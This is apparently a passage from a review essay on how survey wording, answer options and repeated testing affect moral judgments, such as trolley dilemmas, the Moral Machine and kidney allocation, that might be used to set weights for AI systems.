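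The choice of adjective made little difference. Averaged over all the stories, ratings on the nine-point scale were 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The widest gap, 0.36 points, is less than a third of the 1.17 points by which order moved the trolley judgments. Adding "morally" made people a little more lenient, mostly towards disgusting acts such as unconventional eating. O'Hara and colleagues found no wording effects in the stories about lying or about accidents that depend on luck. For disgusting acts and offences without a victim, the adjective changed how strongly people condemned the acts but did not switch them from disapproval to approval.

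Other near-synonyms are less interchangeable. O'Hara and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of attitude surveys in which people hesitated to forbid things that they were willing not to allow, although the two have the same effect. A survey used to write rules for chatbots may well produce a shorter list of banned topics if it asks what a chatbot should be forbidden to discuss than if it asks what a chatbot should not be allowed to discuss.

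People become more willing to sacrifice one person for several when they read the dilemma in a foreign language, a pattern called the moral foreign-language effect. In *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) pooled 19 papers with 9,672 participants and found an average effect of 0.23, on a scale nearly identical to Cohen's d. The effect was 0.32 in personal dilemmas such as the footbridge case, enough to raise the share of people willing to make the sacrifice from 50% to about 64%. In impersonal dilemmas such as the switch case, it was 0.11, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

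Another meta-analysis, *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022), also found the effect in footbridge dilemmas. People who spoke the foreign language better were less likely to choose the sacrifice. This fits a small experiment, *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023), in which 52 students fluent in Catalan and Spanish from an early age gave similar answers in both languages. A later review, *Beyond Trolleyology*, describes even the effect in personal dilemmas as below the usual benchmark for a small effect. That is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' figure of 0.32, since the benchmark is 0.2.

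Researchers also disagree about why using a foreign language changes people's moral choices. Stankovic and colleagues suggest that people may be less emotionally attached to a language they learned later. According to *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable*, a foreign language can reduce distress, but direct tests indicate that this reduction does not explain the change in moral choices. Instead, different reasons and norms may come to mind in each language.

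Some AI surveys probably mix native and non-native readers. OpenAI's participants in 19 countries all had to read English, so some presumably judged the chatbot's answers in a second language. Trolley experiments can't show how much this mattered for questions about politics or graphic content, but some of the apparent differences between countries could come from whether participants were reading in their native language.

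### How many people would change their answer

Philosophers disagree about whether framing effects are large enough to discredit moral judgments. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the study of adjectives and the meta-analysis, argued that intuitions subject to framing effects are unreliable and need independent support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, answered that reliability depends on how likely a person would have been to reach the opposite judgment if the frame alone had changed, so the existence of an effect is not enough to show that intuitions are unreliable.

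Demaree-Cotton uses subtraction to estimate how likely the order of cases is to determine a person's judgment. In one experiment, a man selling a car lies about a defect, and participants rate the lie when the buyer is a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger. When the friend came first, 66% did. The difference is 22 percentage points, so she puts the chance that order determined a random participant's judgment at 22%, and the chance that it made no difference at 78%. McDonald and colleagues report her overall conclusion that about 80% of intuitions stay the same under reframing.

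McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not show how many individuals would change their answers. In the car example, suppose the same 100 people could answer afresh in both orders, and the number who think lying to a friend is worse falls from 88 in the first order to 66 in the second. If everyone who changes does so in the same direction, 22 people change. But the 12 who disagree in the first order might all agree in the second. Then 34 others must change in the opposite direction to bring the total down to 66, and 46 people change altogether.

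| Experiment | Group results | Fewest people who would change | Most people who could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about a car | 88% and 66% | 22% | 46% |
| Disease problem, 1981 | 72% and 22% | 50% | 94% |
| Disease-type problems, philosophers | 79% and 32% | 47% | 89% |

Demaree-Cotton's figure is therefore the minimum. It is accurate if, as she assumes, a frame never shifts anyone's answer against its usual direction. That assumption may be nearly true for a blunt contrast between saving and killing, but it is less plausible for order effects, because one person may try to be consistent with an earlier answer while another reacts against it.

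The two sides also include different experiments. Demaree-Cotton left out studies that asked people what they would choose or prefer rather than what is morally right, a rule that seems to exclude the disease problem. McDonald and colleagues have a similar rule but treat the disease problem as a moral judgment, and it dominates their evidence. Their broader selection is more relevant to surveys used in AI systems, because pairwise comparisons ask people to choose.

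If a program averages everybody's weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues' did, its designer needs the difference between the groups, because individual changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. If the program is supposed to follow one person's weights, such as a doctor's or a patient's, the designer needs to account for every change.

To find out how many individuals change their answers, researchers need to show the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They argue that comparisons between groups cannot accurately measure the extent of moral framing effects, and they conclude only that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. They also describe all earlier work as comparing separate groups, but McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles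 in which the same people saw both frames. The average effect in those articles was d = 0.67. This can't be compared with the 0.50 for separate groups, because the calculation divides by how much individuals' changes vary instead of by how much their answers vary.

People tested twice sometimes change their answers even when the wording stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022, *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*) repeated sacrificial dilemmas after about a week and found that 10% of participants moved to the other side of the scale on the footbridge case and 20% did on a case involving gas. When researchers count changes between two frames, they need to subtract changes like these before attributing the rest to the frame. People may also notice that the second version is a rewording of the first, and repeat their answer to look consistent.

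*Fallible but improvable* (2026) describes an experiment that gave people a chance to revise inconsistent moral judgments. In the main study, 1,313 participants judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then judged them again. At first, 62% of the paired answers were inconsistent, though a gap of one point was enough to count, and the average gap was only about one point per pair. In the second round, participants fully resolved 38% of the inconsistencies when the cases again appeared on separate screens, and 52% when each pair appeared on one screen.

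That seems to favour pairwise comparisons, which put both options on the screen together. But showing options side by side can also change which one people think is worse. *Moral preference reversals* reports that people who rated acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. People who saw the two acts together thought the indirect killing was worse, presumably because the comparison made it easier to notice that the direct killing saves more lives. So a designer who derives weights from ratings of single cases and one who derives them from pairs might rank the same two options differently, even with the same respondents.

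### Whether the two versions mean the same

All of this assumes that the two descriptions state the same facts, which some researchers doubt. People may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die". On that reading, Program A saves 200 people or more, while the gamble saves 200 on average, so A looks better. Under Program C, 400 or more die, while under the gamble 400 die on average, so the gamble looks better. Someone who chose A in one version and the gamble in the other would then be consistent.

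Schwitzgebel and Cushman have two replies. First, the framing affected philosophers familiar with the problem as much as it affected other academics, though those philosophers presumably knew that the numbers were exact. Second, the frame people saw first also influenced their answer to the next problem, whereas a description should have the same effect in either position if people were simply reading the words this way. These replies weaken the objection but don't refute it, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open that some other reading might make the answers rational. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* cites work from outside ethics in which framing effects disappeared once the problems were described more fully, as one would expect if people had been filling gaps in the short version.

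The same doubt arises about saving and killing. A reader of Horvath and Wiegmann's account suggested that describing the result as "the fisherman being killed" might hint at an intention to kill. Horvath and Wiegmann replied that nothing in the story suggests one, so anyone who infers it has misread the case.

McDonald and colleagues say that the objection has to be settled case by case, which is surely right for philosophy. But a survey designer has a problem whether or not the two descriptions mean the same thing. If they do, the answers are unreliable. If they don't, the answers may be entirely sensible, but they respond to a question the designer didn't intend to ask, so the weight fitted to them is invalid. An easy partial remedy in the disease problem is to state that exactly 200 people will live and exactly 400 will die.

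### Which findings have held up

Experimental philosophy, the field behind many of these studies, has a fairly good replication record. Florian Cova and colleagues repeated 40 of its published experiments and reproduced about 70% of the findings. That rate covers many topics besides moral judgment, so the replication record of each effect is more useful here.

The framing effect in the disease problem is the best established. Researchers have reproduced it many times, and it was the largest of the five effects that Horvath and Wiegmann tested. They have also repeatedly reproduced the order effect on the switch case in large samples. However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman could not reproduce their more unsettling 2012 finding that the order of the cases changed how many philosophers endorsed a general principle. The principle was that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause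 it as a side effect. In 2012, 62% endorsed it after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in another. In 2015, the figures were 59% and 62%, not significantly different.

Some other effects have not held up in later research. Earlier experiments suggested that people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it than when they imagine watching someone else do it, but Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* concludes that the evidence does not support the once-popular claim that disgusting smells or freshly washed hands alter moral judgments, because several direct replications failed and the published results look heavily selected.

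Experiments on describing trolley cases in terms of saving or killing have had mixed results. Petrinovich and O'Neill found that people were more willing to divert the trolley when the description mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the one, and Horvath and Wiegmann found a similar effect with a shark story among laypeople. But in *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, an experiment with 1,040 participants, the framing made no significant difference to choices in the classic trolley dilemma.

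## Experiments on the choice of answer options

A survey can make people choose between two victims, let them say that the difference between the victims should not count, or ask them for a number. The results can differ a great deal between these formats. In one experiment, 88% of participants would save women over men when they had to pick one group, but 98% chose equal treatment when the survey offered that option. The experiment was a response to the Moral Machine, where every question had exactly two answers.

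### Two options in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine went online in June 2016. Awad and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, more than twice the number of decisions used in the voting-based car system. Each crash involves two groups of up to five characters. The player sees a picture of each outcome and clicks on the one they prefer. Players can't leave the choice to chance or say that the difference between the groups should be ignored.

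A session of the Moral Machine game has 13 crashes. Twelve test six contrasts, with two crashes for each: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, young against old, high social status against low, fit against large, and women against men. The other crash is completely random. In every crash the software also varies whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine features allow about 26 million different crashes, so the game can't measure response stability, because a player almost never sees the same crash twice.

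The worldwide AMCEs were largest for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. The next largest were for sparing people crossing legally over those crossing illegally, executives over homeless people, the fit over the less fit, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. The smallest was for staying on course. The effect for age was 0.49, which means that players spared the younger group about 75% of the time, since every crash that tested age set a younger group against an older one. The effect for staying on course was 0.06, which means that players kept the car on course about 53% of the time.

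These figures depend on which groups the designers paired. Awad and colleagues say in their supplementary material that they left out crashes between two similar groups, such as two groups of men. They expect that including equal numbers of both kinds of crash would halve five of the nine effects. In a crash between two young groups, young characters survive half the time, whatever the player thinks about age. If half of the age crashes were of this kind and players' views stayed the same, the effect of 0.49 would fall to about 0.25.

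The players were volunteers who found the website themselves. About 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. The researchers reweighted the American players who had completed a survey so that they matched the US population in age, gender, income and education. Most effects barely changed, and the exception was the small preference for sparing pedestrians. Reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who seek out a game about car crashes and people who don't. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what society prefers.

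Order effects were smaller in the game than the trolley experiments would suggest. The nine effects were very similar wherever a crash came in the sequence and whichever side of the screen an outcome appeared on. Players who opened the written description of a crash showed somewhat stronger preferences than players who relied on the pictures. The averages look steady as long as players always answer the same kind of question.

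### Adding an option for equal treatment

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that the game could not detect a wish for equality because every question assumed that the car would treat people unequally. They tested this with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples built to resemble each country's population. Each question dealt with one feature, and together the questions covered all nine features except pets. Half of the participants had to say which group a self-driving car should kill and which it should save. The others could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally.

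When respondents had to choose whom a self-driving car should save, 87.7% chose women over men. When they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for every other feature except the number of lives, where respondents still wanted the car to save more people.

Bigman and Gray say that their two-option results closely match the Moral Machine's. The directions match, but the sizes of the effects can differ a lot. With two options, 87.7% favoured women and 12.3% favoured men, a gap of 0.75. That is larger than the Moral Machine's effect for age, even though gender had one of the weakest effects in the game. A likely reason is that the game's players could always consider another factor, such as whether the car had to swerve, while Bigman and Gray's participants had only gender. People may use gender to settle a question that they would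 otherwise leave open. If so, a forced choice measures the direction of their preference but not its strength.

In a second study with 843 Americans, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities again wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers.

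In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives and whether the car would have to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9%. This choice is closer to one a regulator might face, but it bundles the personal features together. Someone who would spare children but finds it repugnant to favour the rich would have to reject the second car, so the result is weak evidence of views on age alone.

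Bigman and Gray also argue that if the Moral Machine had made players choose between black and white victims, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars that discriminate by race. They think the same reasoning applies to gender, age and class.

### The reply from the Moral Machine's designers

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), the designers accept that the method of measurement can affect the results, and that players had no way to say outright that age should not count. But they argue that a player who thought so could ignore age, because every crash also differed in at least one other respect, and that if millions of players had done that, age would have ended up at the bottom of the list.

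This is a good argument that many players used age, but it doesn't show that most did. Suppose 49% of players always spare the younger group and the other 51% ignore age. The effect of age is 1 for the 49% and 0 for the 51%, so the AMCE is 0.49. Real players were surely more mixed, but a strong AMCE is still compatible with a majority that would rather leave the feature out.

Awad and colleagues also object to how Bigman and Gray worded the third option. The first two options were to kill children and save elderly people, or the reverse. The third, to treat their lives equally, didn't mention killing. An equally accurate version would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and presumably fewer people would choose it. The wording in the second study fell between these two, and the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions.

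Some of that drop may come from differences between the samples rather than from the wording. The first study recruited samples resembling the populations of two countries, while the second used an American panel on Mechanical Turk with an average age of 35. The objection matters more for some features than others. Support for ignoring gender fell only from 97.9% to 92.6%, whereas support for ignoring age fell from 77.3% to 61.1%.

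The reply also presents unpublished data from the game itself. After judging 13 crashes, players could open a page with a slider for each of the nine features. The age slider, for instance, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and players who wanted equal treatment could put it in the middle. At least one slider was moved by 585,531 players.

Players' slider settings still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people who cross legally. The most common setting was neutral for swerving, pedestrians, fitness and gender, where players had shown weak preferences in the game. The result changed only for social status, where players had favoured high-status characters in the crashes but most often set the slider to treat high- and low-status characters equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices in the crashes had revealed an implicit bias, and that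 players would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

However, each slider started at a rough estimate of the player's preference, based on the crashes they had just judged, rather than in the middle. A player who had spared the young would have found the age slider already set in that direction, and may have left it there or moved it only a little. Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the players who had moved the relevant slider and found the same pattern. This check excludes players who ignored the slider but still includes any who adjusted it too little.

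The slider results are more convincing for status than for age because of where the sliders started. Many players had to move the slider away from their own earlier choices to treat rich and poor equally, while most could favour the young by staying near the starting position. Some players had also just seen their choices compared with the average of other players, which may have influenced their settings.

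### What equal treatment would require

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that people who ask for equality mostly want impartiality, which they define as not letting victims' personal characteristics influence the decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for a decision but doesn't determine what the car should do. If the car must hit either a man or a woman, for example, it needs a further rule to choose between them.

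Several rules would avoid using the victims' gender as a reason to prefer one of them. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and could swerve and kill a man instead. The car could always stay on course, in which case the woman dies. It could choose at random, which gives each person an equal chance of surviving. It could also alternate between male and female victims from one crash to the next. Only some of these rules give both people the same chance.

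A rule applied on its own can also produce a very bad outcome. Paulo and colleagues describe a car about to hit a mother and child, where swerving left would kill only the child and swerving right would kill only the mother. Staying on course treats the two impartially but kills both. A sensible program would first rule out any option that causes an unnecessary death and then choose at random between the other two.

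Earlier research had mostly considered random choice. Paulo and colleagues describe work by De Freitas and Cikara (2021), who found that people were less outraged by cars that chose victims at random than by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group. People objected to deliberate killing even when the victims were not from the group they favoured. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) found that people preferred random outcomes both in hypothetical cases and in decisions with real incentives. Paulo and colleagues think people like random choice in these experiments because it is impartial, not because they care about randomness itself.

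In one experiment, 102 people faced three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each dilemma appeared three times, with inaction, random choice or alternation as the impartial third option. Participants chose inaction 76% of the time, random choice 67% and alternation 61%. Moral Machine players had only a slight preference for staying on course, but they had to weigh it against every other difference between the groups. In this experiment, inaction was a way to avoid choosing a victim.

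The type of victim affected participants' answers more than the rule did. Participants chose impartiality in 90% of answers about gender, 74% about status and 41% about age. In the other 59% of answers about age, they saved the child, whereas Bigman and Gray had found majorities of 77% and 61% for ignoring age.

| Third option in the question about age | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Treat the lives of both groups equally | 77% |
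| Decide without considering personal features | 61% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (average of three) | 41% |

The table's three rows come from different samples, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the results are hard to compare, so the table is only weak evidence that support for equality fades as people learn what it involves. The last figure also comes from only 102 participants and could be off by almost ten percentage points. An experiment that randomly assigned people to these wordings would give stronger evidence.

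### Coin flips between kidney patients

Respondents in a kidney survey have no obvious way to avoid choosing through inaction, as they might by letting a car stay on course, but they can flip a coin. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) asked 62 people to choose between patients or to "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney", and asked another 60 to choose without the coin option. Participants who had the option used it in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%.

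A designer could leave such answers out afterwards or count each one as half a vote for each patient. Both methods gave results that differed from the forced choices, as the following calculation from the published counts shows.

| How the survey handles indecision | Share for the more popular patient | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't allow a coin flip | 83% | 1.62 |
| It allows coin flips but leaves them out of the count | 89% | 2.06 |
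| It counts each coin flip as half a vote for each patient | 77% | 1.22 |

Leaving out the coin flips overstates the majority because it removes the people who found the choice hardest, while splitting them evenly understates it. If the two groups of participants had similar views, the people who wanted a coin flip would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time if they had been forced to choose. Many of them probably leaned towards one patient without thinking that this should decide who gets the kidney.

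Freedman and colleagues didn't offer a coin flip as an answer in their kidney survey, although the standard program already breaks ties arbitrarily, much as a coin flip would. Participants could say how to replace that practice, but not that they would prefer to keep it.

The wording of an indecisive answer may matter too. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) includes prompts that offer language models a coin flip, and others that replace it with a statement such as "Both patients deserve the kidney". These answers are different, since someone may want a coin flip if the patients seem equally deserving, if no difference between them seems relevant, or if choosing feels intolerable.

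### Choosing, rating and matching

Researchers can show participants the same two acts and ask for a choice, a rating or a number. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies of this kind with a total of 719 people. Landy and colleagues compared judging acts separately with judging them together. They also compared choosing and rating with matching, in which participants fill in a missing number to make two acts equally right.

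One act was to kill a person directly and violently to save 100 others, and the other was to kill a person indirectly to save five. In the matching version, the researchers might leave out the 100 and ask how many people the violent killing would have to save to be as right as the indirect one. If a participant writes 40, the researchers infer that the participant would consider the violent killing the better act, because it saves 100 people, which is more than 40.

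*Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), a conference poster on the same research, gives detailed results. Participants who chose between the acts favoured the violent killing in 60% of the pairs, while those who filled in a number implied that preference in 92%. In another experiment, the figures were 53% for participants who gave ratings and 93% for those who filled in a number.

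These comparisons used separate groups, so the researchers also invited 134 students to two sessions about two weeks apart. The students favoured the violent killing in 54% of pairs when choosing, 52% when rating and 86% when filling in numbers. The negligible difference between choosing and rating cannot explain the rise to 86%, and neither can differences between groups, because the same students took part throughout. Their answers may have drifted somewhat over the two weeks, but the separate groups had shown the same gap without any delay.

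When people judged the two acts together instead of separately, the gap between the ratings nearly disappeared and reversed only slightly. On the poster, people who judged the acts separately gave the indirect killing an average rating of 1.32 and the violent one 0.13. People who saw them together gave average ratings of 0.50 and 0.59, respectively.

Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found similar patterns in a setting closer to the uses of AI. In three studies, 500 people judged programs for cancer patients, some with better survival and others with less suffering. Participants gave more priority to survival when they filled in a number than when they chose or rated programs. They also gave it more priority when they saw two programs side by side than when they saw them one after the other.

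Lemli and Landy explain that painful symptoms are easy to react to on their own, whereas a survival rate is hard to judge without another to compare it with. Matching forces people to trade one feature against the other, so they pay more attention to the numbers. If this also holds for kidney allocation, a matching survey would give life-years a larger weight than a survey of pairwise comparisons. In *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?*, Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues (2026) also found reversals outside life-and-death decisions, across choice, rating and matching, when people judged how much punishment negligent acts deserve.

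Seeing cases together can also change the principle people follow. Barak Corren and colleagues (2016) found that people who considered two problems like the switch and footbridge cases together tended to stop distinguishing between intended deaths and side effects. Some accepted the harmful act in both cases because it saved more lives, while others rejected it in both. Average weights could hide these opposite changes.

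### Compromises

Some dilemmas have only two options because a researcher wrote them that way. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on situations that an AI system might face. One added option was a compromise that kept something from both sides, and the other changed the terms of the conflict. Five people then judged each four-option dilemma.

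About 60% of participants' choices went to the added options, but choosing at random among the four options would have given 50%. The compromise alone attracted 35% to 38% of choices, depending on whether a person or the language model GPT-5 had written it. Choi and colleagues warn that their instructions emphasised feasibility and resolving conflict, which may have made the added options more attractive.

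They then used a language model to label the values behind people's choices in the two-option and four-option versions. People often chose a new option, but the share of choices expressing any one value, such as justice or freedom, changed by less than six percentage points. This analysis depends on the model's labels, so it is only modest evidence that people were pursuing the same aims in both versions.

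Fifteen language models chose the added options 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had, while people chose both sets at nearly the same rate. The two sets belonged to different dilemmas, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, a developer who used models in place of survey respondents might find a strong preference for compromise that people don't share.

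An extra option can also change how people see the original two. Choi and colleagues cite work by Di Nucci (2013), in which fewer people were willing to divert the trolley towards a bystander if they could sacrifice themselves instead. They also cite Guzmán and colleagues (2022), who found that 71% of 1,745 people chose an intermediate option in at least one version of a wartime dilemma. Neither result carries over directly to dilemmas about kidneys or failing brakes, where a compromise may not be possible. The results matter more for chatbots, which can often suggest an option that nobody listed.

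### One preference or several

Awad and colleagues leave open whether different methods imperfectly measure one stable set of preferences or bring out different parts of a set that people have never made consistent. If the preferences are stable, a designer should be able to recover them by asking better questions, but if people form them in response to the question, the designer has to decide which question is the right one to ask.

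The results on gender are consistent with a single preference. Someone can want cars to ignore gender and still choose to save the woman when the survey offers no other option. The answers become misleading only if a programmer treats the forced choice as a wish for cars to favour women.

The matching results are harder to explain this way. When a person chooses the indirect killing but then gives a number that makes the violent one better, no fixed ranking of the two acts can produce both answers. Landy and colleagues conclude that people sometimes construct moral judgments on the spot. That seems right for these cases, but it doesn't follow that people construct all their moral judgments on the spot.

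Answers about age and status may also depend on whether people are judging a crash or choosing a policy. Moral Machine participants judged what one car should do in a crash, whereas Bigman and Gray asked participants how all self-driving cars should be programmed. A person may spare an executive over a homeless person in one imagined crash and still oppose a rule that makes all homeless people less safe. Because a program applies its weights to everyone, the policy question is more relevant to most AI systems, provided that people understand what each policy would do.

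The table compares the most common answers for each feature across the car studies.

| Feature | Moral Machine crashes | Moral Machine sliders | Bigman and Gray, with a third option | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | humans | humans | not asked | not asked |
| More or fewer lives | more | more | more | not asked |
| Young or old | young | young | equal | young |
| Crossing legally or illegally | legally | legally | equal in study 1, lawful in study 2 | not asked |
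| High or low status | high | equal | equal | equal |
| Fit or large | fit | equal | equal | not asked |
| Women or men | women | equal | equal | equal |
| Pedestrians or passengers | pedestrians | equal | equal | not asked |
| Staying on course or swerving | staying | equal | equal | not asked |

The most common answer did not switch to the opposite side, such as saving the old over the young, in any of these studies. When it changed, it usually went from a preference to no preference. Saving more lives was the only preference that held under all three methods that tested it, and saving humans over pets held in both of its tests. The preferences for the young and the law-abiding were strong in some studies, but in others people chose equal treatment instead. For status, fitness and gender, people favoured one side in the crash scenarios but mostly chose equal treatment when it was an option,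 so a designer has little reason to make a car take these features into account.

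## Asking the same people again

The experiments on framing and answer options all changed something about the question. Some answers change even when the question stays the same, and researchers can measure how many by asking the same people again a few days or weeks later. Few have done this for moral questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found only one earlier study, by Helzer and colleagues in 2017, that had directly tested the stability of moral judgments.

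### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Of these, 241 gave usable answers in a third round about a week later. In each dilemma, a character could sacrifice one person to save five. In one, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient for his organs. Participants rated whether the character should do it on a scale from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), where 4 meant neither. The researchers changed the characters' names between the first two rounds so that participants would be less likely to remember the stories.

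About half of the ratings changed between the first two rounds, often by only a point or so. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not", ranging from 8% for the surgeon case to 20% for a case about diverting poisonous gas. People who changed sides moved by an average of 3.6 points, which is more than a slight drift across neutral. The test-retest correlation was 0.66, the same as Helzer and colleagues had found and slightly below the usual benchmark of 0.70. The correlation between the second and third rounds was higher, at 0.74, and 12% of ratings crossed the midpoint.

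Many people changed sides on one or two dilemmas, but very few did on most of them. Over the first week, 46% of participants never crossed the midpoint, 33% crossed it on one dilemma and 16% on two. The changes were spread across too many people to have come from a handful of careless respondents.

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) did not find answers to sacrificial dilemmas less stable than answers to two questionnaires in which people agree or disagree with general statements, such as that people should be willing to do anything to help a family member. Rehren had expected the questionnaire answers to be steadier, which was plausible because philosophers write the dilemmas to be hard. Over about a month, the questionnaires' test-retest correlations ran from 0.46 to 0.87, with the dilemmas in the middle of that range. Over two and a half years, only 13% to 20%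 of answers to one questionnaire changed sides, hardly more than for the dilemmas in a week. The comparison is loose because the studies used different people and scales. But if opinions drifted steadily, far more answers should change in two years than in a week, so much of the movement is presumably variation that would show up between any two occasions, however close together.

### Kidney choices in up to ten sessions

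In a sacrificial dilemma, participants decide whether someone should act or leave things alone, whereas in a survey for an AI system they usually choose which of two people should get something. Boerstler and colleagues therefore ran two studies in which participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs were repeated in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise.

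The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who had answered at least half of the questions. In the second study, the patients differed in life-years gained, elderly dependents, waiting time, working hours after the operation and obesity. Three of the six repeated pairs were uncontroversial, with nearly everyone choosing the same patient, and the other three divided the participants. Response stability, the share of times a person gives their more frequent answer, was about 99% for the uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% for the controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

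These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 14% who changed sides on the dilemmas. Someone who picks patient A 85% of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 26% of the time. Some participants were much steadier than others, which lowers the average rate of disagreement. Based on the published spread, the same person's two answers to a controversial pair would differ roughly a fifth of the time, about as often as people changed sides on the gas case, the least stable of the dilemmas.

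Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often two of a person's models would choose the same patient. In the second study, the models agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. Some of the disagreement arises because 60 answers are too few to pin down a model. To measure this effect, the researchers simulated respondents who always followed the same list of priorities, starting with whoever had waited longer. Models fitted to these respondents' answers agreed only 89% of the time, so real participants fell about 9 percentage points short of the level expected from perfectly consistent people.

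Boerstler and colleagues take this shortfall as evidence that people changed how they made decisions. But the invented respondents made no errors, so the shortfall could just as well come from people whose priorities stayed the same but who answered somewhat unpredictably. The researchers were also surprised that models of two different people agreed 73% of the time, only about 6 points less than two models of the same person. But they had fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, which makes those models more accurate, so the true gap is probably wider.

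### A larger study with 404 people

Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 remained after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks. The results describe the 404 people, 29% of the original participants, who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Only 132 completed all five. People who keep coming back for 22-minute surveys and pass the checks are probably more careful than those who drop out, so the instability in the full group may well have been higher.

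Six pairs appeared twice in every session. Instability, the share of times a person gave their less frequent answer, averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair. It was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and higher when the features were evenly divided.

On this measure, a person who guesses every time has an average response stability of 66%, or 34% instability, so an instability of 20% is more than halfway to pure guessing. The guesser's stability is above 50% because the researchers find out afterwards which answer was more frequent. Each pair appears six times across three sessions, and someone who flips a coin each time will probably give one of the two answers at least four times.

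The weights fitted to different sessions also agreed less as the time between the sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Random slips would reduce agreement equally whether two sessions were two days or eight days apart, so this is better evidence of real drift than a low level of agreement alone. But the drift is slight, since the time gap accounts for less than 2% of the variation in agreement, and it may reflect practice with the survey instead of any change in moral views.

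To find out who was changing, the researchers split the participants at the median twice, once by how stable their answers were and once by how stable their fitted weights were.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted weights | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They used few features and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They also narrowed their focus, but began with a wider mix of features |
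| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used the most features, and the importance of each kept changing |

A split at the median always labels about half of the participants unstable, however steady they are, so the sizes of the groups do not show how common instability is. The proposed mechanisms are also uncertain. People who came to rely on one feature may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have got tired and looked for a shortcut. The participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with stable answers showed the largest mismatch between these ratings and their choices, because they named more features than they seemed to use. The difference between the groups was only borderline significant, but it suggests that some people became consistent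 by ignoring features they thought were important.

The evidence that the least stable group kept revising its priorities is weaker than it looks. The measure adds up the changes in a person's weights from one session to the next, so the total can never fall. Unpredictable answers would produce different fitted weights each time, even if the person's views never changed. The least stable group also answered faster than people with unstable answers but stable weights, which fits carelessness at least as well as moral reflection.

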